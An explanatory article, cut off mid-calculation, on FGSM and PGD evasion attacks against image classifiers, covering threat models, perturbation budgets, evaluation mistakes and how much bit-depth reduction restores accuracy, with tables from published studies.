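# FGSM and PGD attacks on image classifiers, and how much robustness bit-depth reduction restores

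## What the attacker may do and what is measured

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "7" for a handwritten digit or "cat" for a photograph. An evasion attack slightly changes the picture given to a trained classifier so that the classifier returns the wrong label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Bit-depth reduction, one of the defenses that needs the least computation, rounds every pixel to one of a few intensity levels before classification. Published figures for how much this helps differ widely, largely because the attackers in those tests had different knowledge.

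An evasion attacker does not change the training data or the model. Poisoning is a separate kind of attack, in which someone spoils the model before anyone uses it by tampering with the training data.

### Images, classifiers and gradients

A digital image is an array of numbers. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, has grayscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 values each. CIFAR-10 has color photographs in ten classes, each 32 × 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 values. ImageNet photographs are much larger and fall into many more classes. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (full brightness), and most code divides by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1.

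A convolutional network is a function that turns such an array into one score per class. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a typical small one on MNIST. Its two convolutional layers slide small grids of weights across the image and compute a weighted sum at each position. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small neighborhood, and a hidden layer of 128 units feeds ten output scores, one per digit. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

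Training needs a number for how wrong a prediction is, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

L(x, y) = −log f(x)_y

Here x is the image, y its correct label, and f(x)_y the probability that the network assigns to that label. The loss is 0 when this probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. In one example from Hummel and colleagues, the network labeled a clean "7" correctly with probability 0.9986, a loss of about 0.001. After an attack, it labeled the same image a "1" with probability 0.7069. That left at most 0.2931 for "7", so the loss rose to at least 1.23 (calculated from their probabilities with natural logarithms).

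During training, the software computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, meaning how much the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and then shifts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the same backpropagation routine to compute the gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL. For an MNIST digit, this is a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel. Each number is positive if brightening the pixel slightly would raise the loss and negative if darkening it would. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the input gradient once, while projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes it over many small steps.

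### How researchers found these errors

The first evasion attacks were on spam filters, by spammers who misspelled telltale words or padded their messages with innocent ones. The earliest systematic attacks described in *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, targeted linear spam filters. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (presented at a conference in 2013 and posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradient descent instead of manual changes. They attacked a linear support vector machine, a classifier that gives each pixel a fixed weight, and altered a "3" until the machine labeled it a "7", although the result only weakly resembled a 7. They also attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. Adding as few as 5 to 10 keywords to a file was almost always enough to get it past a linear detector. An attacker without access to the detector did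 nearly as well by using a copy trained on 100 samples.

In the same year, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in deep networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) recounts that a standard optimization routine reliably found adversarial examples, and that on some datasets, including ImageNet, people could not tell them from the originals. The same altered image often fooled networks with other architectures or networks trained on other subsets of the data, which counted against the idea that each network had its own random flaws. Shallow linear models were also vulnerable, so depth alone could not be the cause.

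### The attacker's goal, reach and knowledge

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask anyone who tests a defense to first state a threat model, which covers what the attacker wants, may change, and knows. The simplest goal is to get any wrong label. A targeted attacker wants a particular wrong label, which is harder to get.

For images, the usual limit on what the attacker may change is the L∞ norm, the largest absolute change among all pixel values:

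‖x′ − x‖∞ = maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

ε is the perturbation budget. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), which proposed bit-depth reduction as a defense, explains that the attacker may alter every pixel by up to ε. The altered values must also stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and colleagues concede that such norm limits match real threats poorly, since a real attacker could rotate an image or cover part of it. They defend the limits as precise enough to test, and argue that a classifier that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too.

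A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can therefore compute gradients. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define black-box access as seeing only the model's outputs, but usage varies. Some researchers allow unlimited queries, some allow a few, and some let the attacker see the training data. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) criticizes this looseness and recommends that any threat model give the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and permission to query the model.

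For preprocessing defenses such as rounding, it matters more whether the attacker knows about the defense. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) defines a static attacker as one who is unaware of the defense and uses existing methods unchanged, and an adaptive attacker as one who knows the defense and designs the attack around it. Both are white-box, so a static attacker can know every weight of the classifier and still compute the perturbation without accounting for the rounding.

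Carlini and colleagues see almost no value in static tests. They rely on Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. Rounding has no key, so by this principle it should withstand an attacker who knows everything about it. Their position seems right for anyone deciding whether to rely on a defense, though static tests still measure a narrower quantity, how much of an existing perturbation the rounding undoes.

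### Perturbation budgets and their scales

Papers state ε on several scales, and a reader can easily misjudge a budget by a factor of two or more. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) lists ε = 8 for CIFAR-10 on the 0–255 scale, which is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the [0, 1] scale. A budget of 0.3 on the [0, 1] scale is about 77 of 255 gray levels. Some code scales pixels to [−1, 1], a range twice as wide, so a budget of 0.3 there is 0.15 on [0, 1]. From here on, budgets are on the [0, 1] scale unless another scale is stated.

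Even after conversion, the usual budgets differ by a factor of ten or more between datasets. The main constraint on a budget is that the attack must not change the correct label. If an attacker could turn a 3 into a real 7, a classifier that answered "7" would be right. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) describes the extreme case of ε = 0.5, where an attacker can make any two images identical by turning every pixel of both to middle gray.

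In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L∞ distance from each training image to the nearest image with a different label. An attacker who can perturb images by half the smallest of these distances could turn two images from different classes into the same image. Yang and colleagues prove that, under any smaller limit, some classifier exists that labels all of those images correctly under every allowed perturbation.

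| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it | Budget in use | In gray levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 or 0.3 | 26 or 77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 | 8 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of classes) | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 | about 1 |

The distances and budgets come from Yang and colleagues, except for the 0.3 budget on MNIST, which *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) lists as the common choice. The last column is calculated from these figures. The distances depend on how many images one compares, because a smaller set is less likely to contain a close pair. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020), with 10,000 images per dataset, reports 0.88 for MNIST and 0.27 for CIFAR-10.

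MNIST allows a large budget because its pixels are mostly near black or near white. At ε = 0.3, a black background pixel can rise to 0.3 and a white stroke can fall to 0.7, which leaves the digit smudged but legible. Photographs don't have this gap between dark and light pixel values. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) cites work in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, an object that has its own ImageNet class, and other work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labelers on CIFAR-10.

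The separation between classes only partly explains the choice of budget. Restricted ImageNet has nearly the same smallest distance between classes as CIFAR-10, yet its budget is about six times smaller. This is probably because ImageNet classifiers fail at such small budgets that testing larger ones would add no information. At a budget of 2/255, Uesato and colleagues reduced the accuracy of three defended ImageNet classifiers to 0% or just above it. Habit probably explains some of the remaining difference.

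### Three measures of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still labels correctly after a named attack at a stated budget. Some papers instead report the attack's success rate, often only on images that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack. A 100% success rate on those images means 0% accuracy under attack.

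Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. In symbols, for a classifier g and an image x with label y, it is the probability that g(x′) = y for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε. An attack tries only some of these perturbations and may miss one that causes an error, so accuracy under attack is either equal to robust accuracy or higher.

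A tester cannot check every perturbation. A CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255 allows up to 17 whole-number settings for each of 3,072 values, or roughly 10^3,780 images (own arithmetic). Random sampling also helps little. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials, where a tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. An attacker who follows the gradient may find one directly.

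The attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues found that their neural-network PDF detectors at first looked much harder to evade than their support vector machines. The networks' output was nearly flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stopped after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled the file toward known legitimate files, the attack no longer stalled and many more files evaded detection. Later authors call this gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but the gradients don't help the attacker find them.

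Uesato and colleagues measured how large the resulting error can be. When they repeated the original style of test on PixelDefend, a defense that cleans up an image before classification, its accuracy under attack was 75% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. A stronger search reduced this to below 10%. They also describe a defended model that lost almost no accuracy to adversarial examples computed on a different, undefended model, but had 0% accuracy against a direct attack. Static tests of preprocessing defenses also compute the perturbation on one function and measure accuracy on another.

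Testers can estimate robust accuracy more closely by running several different attacks and counting an image as a failure if any of them succeeds. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks in this way, and tested it on more than 50 models from 35 published defenses. The result is still an upper limit on robust accuracy. Only a mathematical proof gives a lower limit, and in 2019 Carlini and colleagues described such proofs as often intractable even for modest networks not designed with proof in mind.

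Hummel and colleagues tested rounding on an MNIST network with a clean accuracy of 98.63%. PGD at ε = 0.15, about 38 gray levels, cut accuracy to 32.47%, and rounding the attacked images to 16 levels raised it to 46.56%. Rounding therefore recovered 21% of the lost accuracy (calculated from their percentages). They computed the perturbations on the undefended network and rounded afterwards, so this figure applies to a static attacker. They did not test the defense against an adaptive attacker, who would search for images that stay misclassified after rounding.

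## How to run FGSM and PGD

An attacker uses FGSM or PGD to search for a perturbation δ that raises the loss as much as the budget allows. Both attacks need white-box access and a label, and both move each pixel according to the sign of the input gradient. FGSM computes one gradient per image, while PGD often computes 20 to 100, and far more in the heaviest tests.

### One step: FGSM

The derivation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* replaces the loss near an image x with a straight-line approximation. Writing g for the input gradient ∇ₓL(x, y) of an image with n pixel values,

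L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker chooses the δ values, each between −ε and ε. The terms don't affect one another, so the attacker can maximize each separately. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is δᵢ = +ε, where it is negative the best choice is −ε, and either way the term contributes ε|gᵢ|. This gives the FGSM formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The predicted increase in the loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), which is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient.

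A pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient, because the L∞ limit restricts only the largest change, and moving some pixels less would not allow the attacker to move others more. A pixel whose gradient is exactly zero stays where it is. After the step, the attacker clips every value to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping reduces the predicted increase in the loss, since a pixel that is already black cannot get darker.

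Suppose a linear classifier for three-pixel images has weights (2, −1, 1.5) and zero bias, so its score is 2x₁ − x₂ + 1.5x₃, and it predicts class 1 when the score is positive. For an image that belongs to class 1, the loss rises as the score falls. The loss gradient therefore has the opposite signs to the weights, and at ε = 0.15 the FGSM perturbation is (−0.15, +0.15, −0.15). This lowers the score by 0.15 × (2 + 1 + 1.5) = 0.675, which is enough to change the prediction for both invented images below.

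| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Original pixels | (0.15, 0.70, 0.70) | (0.20, 0.70, 0.60) |
| Original score | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Attacked pixels | (0.00, 0.85, 0.55) | (0.05, 0.85, 0.45) |
| Attacked score | −0.025 | −0.075 |

The smallest budget that brings the score to zero is the score divided by 4.5, or about 0.144 for image A and 0.133 for image B.

In the same example, the straight-line prediction underestimates how much the loss increases. If the classifier converts its score s into a probability 1/(1 + e^−s) for class 1, image A starts with probability 0.657 and a loss of 0.420. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − 0.657) times the weights, so the formula predicts an increase of 0.343 × 4.5 × 0.15 = 0.232. The actual increase is 0.286, because the loss gets steeper as the perturbation grows. The perturbation is still the best one available, because the signs of the gradient are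 the same everywhere in a linear classifier. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* points out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, the model used here.

### Many steps: PGD

In a deep network, the gradient's signs can change as the image changes, so a single long step may overshoot or go the wrong way for many pixels. The basic iterative method, from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), instead takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. It starts from the clean image, changes each pixel by one gray level per step, and clips the result each time so that no pixel leaves the budget or the valid range.

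Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the same procedure into a wider framework and started it from a random point. They wrote robust training as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the weights of the network. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, to find the worst perturbation of one image for fixed weights. The outer minimum is the defender's problem, to find weights for which even the worst perturbation does little harm. FGSM is a one-step attempt at the inner problem and PGD a more thorough one. The name PGD refers to descent because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.

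To attack an image x with label y, the attacker chooses a step size α and a number of steps T, and then does the following:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel and clip the result to [0, 1].
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image and move every pixel by α in the direction of its sign.
3. Clip every pixel to within ε of its original value, which returns the image to the ε-box.
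4. Clip every pixel to [0, 1].
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until T steps are complete, then classify the result.

The two clips can come in either order, and Kurakin and colleagues combine them in one formula. Step 2 must use the gradient at the current image. Mądry and colleagues' update formula omits the step number from the gradient term, so code that followed it literally would use the original image's gradient at every step and move toward the FGSM result.

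PGD does no better than FGSM on the three-pixel classifier. Three steps of 0.05 from clean image A end at (0.00, 0.85, 0.55), the same point FGSM reached. On real networks, Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM sometimes raised the loss faster close to the original image, but PGD always reached a higher loss toward the edge of the box. They also found adversarial perturbations that had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, which a single step along that gradient's signs cannot produce.

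They also tested whether the starting point mattered. For each of five example images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts until the loss leveled off. The runs ended at points far apart, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Five images is a small sample for such a broad claim, though they also supported it by testing other attacks on PGD-trained networks.

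### A model that looks robust under FGSM

Some testers still report FGSM alone because it takes little compute. In the supplement to *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes*, Addepalli, Vivek B.S. and colleagues (2020) show how misleading this can be. They trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST. They used adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated during training. One network was trained on FGSM examples and another on PGD examples.

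| Attack on the test images | Accuracy, trained on FGSM examples | Accuracy, trained on PGD examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 87.4% |
| FGSM | 89.9% | 81.4% |
| Iterative FGSM, 40 steps | 25.3% | 80.2% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 15.5% | 79.1% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 15.1% | 79.0% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 15.0% | 79.0% |

The FGSM-trained network is more than 60 points behind under PGD, but it is ahead in the first two rows, so a tester who had only those rows would choose it.

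FGSM tries only one point in the box for each image, so training on FGSM examples can teach the network to classify that point correctly but not others. Mądry and colleagues trained their smaller CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples at ε = 8/255. It classified 87.4% of clean images correctly, 90.9% under FGSM, and 0.0% after seven steps of PGD. Higher accuracy under attack than on clean images is a warning sign, and here the network had probably learned to use the perturbation as a clue to the label, an effect known as label leaking. Adding a small random perturbation before the FGSM step did not expose the problem, since accuracy was still 90.4%.

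Carlini and colleagues attribute this kind of false robustness to gradient masking. They note that FGSM's inventors offered it to demonstrate the linearity of neural networks, not as a strong test, and they advise against ever using it as the only attack.

### Choosing the settings

Cross-entropy is the usual loss for both attacks. Its gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident, as the factor (1 − 0.657) in the example suggests, but the sign operation discards the gradient's size, so the steps stay the same length. The pixels stop changing only when the network is so confident that the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero. A loss based on the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the wrong classes avoids this. The choice of loss made little difference on Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, where they measured 46.8% accuracy after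 30 steps of PGD with such a loss and 45.8% after 20 steps with cross-entropy.

The loss should use the true label. An attacker who doesn't know it can substitute the predicted label, which is the same for correctly classified images. If an image is already misclassified, this substitution pushes it away from the wrong class and perhaps into the right one, so accuracy under attack comes out too high. A tester can avoid this by counting misclassified images as errors and attacking only the rest.

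For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the desired label and subtracts the signed gradient instead of adding it. Kurakin and colleagues did this on ImageNet, where an untargeted attack may only change the predicted label from one breed of sled dog to another. They targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, which produced errors such as labeling a dog as an airplane.

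The step size α and the number of steps T should be chosen together, because their product is the farthest any pixel can move. From a clean start, α × T must be at least ε for any pixel to reach the edge of the box. From a random start, a pixel may have to cross from one edge to the other, which takes 2ε. For black and white pixels, which make up most of an MNIST image, ε is enough from either start because the valid range cuts off half of their box. The table applies this check to published settings (own arithmetic).

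| Test | Budget ε | Step size × steps | Farthest travel | Travel divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet, clean start | 16 gray levels | 1 × 20 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.30 | 0.01 × 40 | 0.40 | 1.33 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, short run | 8 gray levels | 2 × 7 | 14 | 1.75 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, long run | 8 gray levels | 2 × 20 | 40 | 5 |
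| Hummel and colleagues, MNIST | 0.15 | 0.01 × 20 | 0.20 | 1.33 |
| Hummel and colleagues, MNIST | 0.30 | 0.01 × 20 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

Kurakin and colleagues chose their number of steps with this requirement in mind, using the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε in gray levels. The last row fails the check because Hummel and colleagues kept the same 20 steps of 0.01 for every budget. At ε = 0.30, a black pixel can reach its upper limit only if its random start was at 0.10 or above, which is true of about a third of black pixels. This made little difference here because the attack had already brought accuracy below 1%, but against a more robust network the same settings could make accuracy look much better than it is. Their run at ε = 0.15, which they used to test rounding, passes the check for black and white pixels.

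A very large step also limits the attack. Once α reaches 2ε, each step puts every pixel with a nonzero gradient at an edge of its box, so the attack can no longer try values in between. The settings in the table use steps between ε/30 and ε/4, except for Kurakin and colleagues' step of one gray level, whose size relative to ε depends on the budget.

PGD may need more steps even when its total step length is large enough. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate no longer rises. The 40-step attack that Addepalli and colleagues ran would have passed this check on Fashion-MNIST but not on MNIST, where the accuracy of their FGSM-trained network was 13.8% after 40 steps, 4.9% after 100 and 3.7% after 1,000.

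Restarts repeat the whole attack from new random points. As in AutoAttack, an image counts as a failure if any run succeeds on it. Suppose two runs each succeed on half of the test images. Each run alone gives 50% accuracy, but if they succeed on different halves, the accuracy under attack is 0%. Hummel and colleagues ran PGD at ε = 0.15 with five random seeds and got accuracies between 32.36% and 32.54%. This shows that the average is stable, but counting the worst of the five runs for each image could still give a lower accuracy.

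The benefit of restarts varies. Addepalli and colleagues compared 1 run with 1,000 runs on samples of 1,000 images. The accuracy of their PGD-trained networks fell from 45.3% to 44.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.9% to 90.6% on MNIST. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a larger gap. A 100-step attack without restarts lowered the accuracy of its CIFAR-10 model only from 57.4% to 57.2%, while an outside evaluator who used 100 steps and 1,000 restarts got 52.9%. The evaluator used only 1,000 test images, which gives a sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points (own arithmetic), so the choice of images probably explains only part of the difference.

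Running PGD for 100 steps with 1,000 restarts takes 100,000 gradient computations per image. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) argues that much of this work is wasted, because random starts ignore the model under attack and giving every image the same number of steps uses computation on images that are hard to attack. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), accuracy leveled off over 1,000 restarts of a 50-step PGD attack but stayed above the accuracy under AutoAttack. After a few dozen restarts, a different kind of attack is probably a better use of computing time than more restarts.

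### Common faults and how they show

Most mistakes in attack code weaken the attack, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Libraries such as CleverHans and Foolbox help, but the tester still has to give them the right scale and model.

The easiest mistake to make is using the wrong pixel scale. With ε = 0.3 on images that run from 0 to 255, the attack changes almost nothing and accuracy stays at its clean value, while ε = 8 on images that run from 0 to 1 turns nearly every pixel black or white. Published values of ε can also be on other scales. In the best-known picture in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, ε = 0.007 is one gray level after the network's own conversion of the pixels, according to the caption. On a [0, 1] scale, it would be 1.8 gray levels. The same paper's ε = 0.1 for CIFAR-10 applies to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about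 0.5. Printing the largest pixel change and the range of the attacked images, both on the [0, 1] scale, catches this kind of error.

Normalization causes a similar problem. Many networks take inputs that have been normalized by subtracting a mean from each pixel value and dividing by a standard deviation. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, for example, an attacker who adds 8/255 to the normalized values changes the real pixels by only 2/255. If the code then clips the normalized values to [0, 1], every real pixel value below 0.5 rises to 0.5, and every value above 0.75 drops to 0.75. Accuracy at ε = 0 should equal clean accuracy, so a difference between them reveals the bad clip. Making normalization the first layer of the model fixes both errors, because the gradient then passes through it and the attack works on real pixels.

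Dropout switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting, and the software has to turn it off for testing. If it stays on, the same image gets different scores each time, and each gradient comes from a slightly different network. These noisy gradients can raise the measured accuracy by weakening the attack, but restarts can lower it because each one adds another chance of a random error. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) similarly notes that a classifier that is random by design will probably reject even a clean image at least once if tested often enough. Classifying the same clean images twice and comparing the scores shows whether dropout is still on.

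Saving the attacked images as 8-bit files can undo part of the attack because it slightly reduces their bit depth. Rounding erases any change smaller than half a level, about 0.002. A budget of 0.03 is 7.65 levels, which rounds to 8 and slightly exceeds the budget. Code that truncates instead of rounding turns it into 7 levels upward and 8 downward. Accuracy then differs between the images in memory and those reloaded from disk. A tester who needs files should choose ε as a whole number of levels, save in a lossless format, and measure the accuracy and the largest change on the reloaded images.

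PGD can do worse than FGSM for several reasons, including steps that cover too little distance in total, steps that are too large, and gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues list the comparison between the two attacks among their basic checks. Two others are that a larger budget should always fool more images and that a very large one should reduce accuracy to random guessing. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), a critique of a defense called Sabre, includes the objection, made in reply to the critic, that iterative attacks would beat single-step attacks if they perturbed only images that the classifier still gets right. An iterative attack can push an image past an error and back into the correct class. But the attacker can keep the first misclassified version, so the objection explains the bad result without making the test any stronger.

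*Robust Image Classification* (Waghela, Sen and Rakshit, 2024) reports figures for Fashion-MNIST that fail all three checks. Accuracy under PGD is 29.47% at ε = 0.10 and 29.48% at ε = 0.40, and barely changes in between. FGSM lowers accuracy further, to 24.35% at ε = 0.40, but random guessing among ten classes would give 10%. Clean accuracy is 90.77% in the FGSM experiment and 96.03% in the PGD experiment, so the two attacks may have been run on different networks or different images. The PGD plateau could occur because the steps were too small or too few to use the larger ε, or because a fixed group of images had zero gradients. The paper gives neither the step size nor the number of steps, so readers can't tell which.

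## How accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows, and why

When an attack works properly on an undefended network, accuracy keeps falling as the budget grows until it is almost zero, without the plateau that Waghela and colleagues reported. Hummel and colleagues measured this curve at seven budgets for their small MNIST network, which they trained for only two epochs, or passes through the training images.

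| Budget ε | In gray levels | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0 | 98.63% | 98.63% | 0.00 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 97.67% | 97.58% | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 13 | 95.03% | 93.90% | 1.13 |
| 0.10 | 26 | 84.62% | 75.14% | 9.48 |
| 0.15 | 38 | 60.20% | 32.47% | 27.73 |
| 0.20 | 51 | 27.89% | 6.02% | 21.87 |
| 0.30 | 77 | 1.72% | 0.41% | 1.31 |

A perturbation budget of 5 gray levels lowers the network's accuracy by about one percentage point. Between ε = 0.10 and ε = 0.20, accuracy under PGD falls by 69 points. At ε = 0.30, the network correctly labels 172 of the 10,000 test images under FGSM and 41 under PGD. The PGD count may be slightly too high because 20 steps of 0.01 cannot move every pixel by the full 0.30.

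All of these figures come from a single trained network, which Hummel and colleagues did not retrain, so the variation between training runs is unknown. Results can also differ greatly between network designs. In *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), Podder and Ghosh ran FGSM with ε = 0.1 against an MNIST network that, despite the paper's title, has no convolutional layers, only a hidden layer of 128 units that takes all 784 pixels as input. Its accuracy fell to 10%, while the convolutional network of Hummel and colleagues kept 84.62% at the same budget. Architecture probably explains part of the difference, since each hidden unit in the dense network adds up changes from the whole image, while a convolutional unit sees only a small patch. But the networks were also trained differently, so the comparison can't show which caused the gap.

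Podder and Ghosh also list accuracies under FGSM of 12% for CIFAR-10, 4% for CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and 19% for Fashion-MNIST. These three figures probably come from budgets larger than 0.1 or a different pixel scale. A budget of 0.1 on a [0, 1] scale cannot lower the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image quality, below 20 decibels (my calculation). The ratio was 22.27 for their MNIST images, but 18.60, 8.99 and 4.28 for the other three sets.

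### Undefended networks on other datasets

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, got a baseline for their tests of rounding by attacking undefended networks on five datasets, all with natural training (training on unmodified images). Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give a more recent figure for CIFAR-10 from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack.

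| Dataset | Budget ε | Attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | PGD, 100 steps | 99.17% | 0.00% | Chen and colleagues |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | PGD, 100 steps | 91.18% | 0.00% | Chen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | PGD, 40 steps | 95.01% | 4.20% | Chen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 94.78% | 0% | Salvatore and colleagues |
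| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 8/255 | PGD, 40 steps | 97.35% | 7.83% | Chen and colleagues |
| ImageNet subset | 1/255 | PGD, 1 step | 94.50% | 27.50% | Chen and colleagues |

If an attack reduces accuracy to zero, robust accuracy on those test images is also zero. A perturbation of two gray levels is nearly enough to ruin a CIFAR-10 network that labels 95% of clean images correctly. On the ImageNet subset, a single step of one gray level lowered accuracy by 67 percentage points, and more steps would presumably have lowered it further.

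Clean accuracy poorly predicts accuracy under attack. Chen and colleagues reduced accuracy on Fashion-MNIST to zero at ε = 0.1, a budget at which the MNIST network of Hummel and colleagues kept 75% under a shorter PGD attack. Clothing images contain more intermediate grays than digit images, and classes such as shirts and coats look more alike than digits do. The traffic-sign network was more robust than the CIFAR-10 network, keeping some accuracy at four times the budget. That result slightly overstates its robustness, because Chen and colleagues had removed the darkest images, which they considered easier to attack.

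The 2026 figure for CIFAR-10 comes from a WideResNet-28-10, a 2016 design. Salvatore and colleagues also list a ResNet-50, a 2015 design, with 76.52% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy on ImageNet. These results don't cover the newest architectures, but both networks are far larger than the MNIST network and no harder to fool.

### What the shape of the curve shows

Each image x has a distance d(x), the size of the smallest L∞ change that makes the classifier get it wrong. An image the classifier already gets wrong has distance zero. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images with d(x) > ε.

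The curve is therefore steepest at the budgets where most of the distances lie. Subtracting neighboring rows of the MNIST results gives a rough distribution of those distances (my calculation).

| Distance to the nearest error found | Share of images, FGSM | Share of images, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (wrong without an attack) | 1.37% | 1.37% |
| 0 to 0.02 | 0.96% | 1.05% |
| 0.02 to 0.05 | 2.64% | 3.68% |
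| 0.05 to 0.10 | 10.41% | 18.76% |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 24.42% | 42.67% |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 32.31% | 26.45% |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 26.17% | 5.61% |
| More than 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% |

By linear interpolation, half of the test images have a misclassified input within about 0.13 under PGD and 0.17 under FGSM. The nearest misclassified input is at most as far away as the one an attack finds, and usually closer.

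The subtraction is only approximate because Hummel and colleagues ran a separate attack at each budget. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full ε without trying smaller changes, so it can fool the network on an image at 0.10 and fail on the same image at 0.15. The differences between rows are therefore net changes. To get actual distances, a tester can count every adversarial example found at a small budget at all larger budgets too, since it also lies within those.

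On color images, even a budget of one gray level (1/255) can lower accuracy sharply, whereas the MNIST network had a range of harmless budgets. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), which is about making training data useless for learning, reports FGSM tests of several ResNet-18 networks. The accuracy of one, in a column labeled "clean", fell from 91.16% without an attack to 63.42% at 1/255, 41.17% at 2/255, 21.44% at 4/255 and 12.18% at 8/255, with the largest drop at the first gray level. Half of the images are misclassified at a budget of about 1.6 gray levels, compared with 42 for FGSM on the MNIST network (own arithmetic).

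The data allow far larger distances. Yang and colleagues' measurements imply that some classifier could label every MNIST training image correctly at any budget below 0.369, about three times the median distance for Hummel and colleagues' network. For CIFAR-10, the corresponding limit is 27 gray levels, and Chen and colleagues needed only 2 to fool their network on almost every image. At ε = 0.5, however, an attacker can turn every image the same gray, so no classifier's robust accuracy can exceed the share of the most common class, about a tenth on MNIST.

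### How small changes add up

A single pixel has little influence on the output of a typical classifier, but the attacker changes hundreds or thousands of pixels in a coordinated way. Suppose a linear score over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image has weights with an average size of 0.05, an invented value. Moving every pixel by 0.15 in the direction that lowers the score changes it by

784 × 0.05 × 0.15 ≈ 5.9

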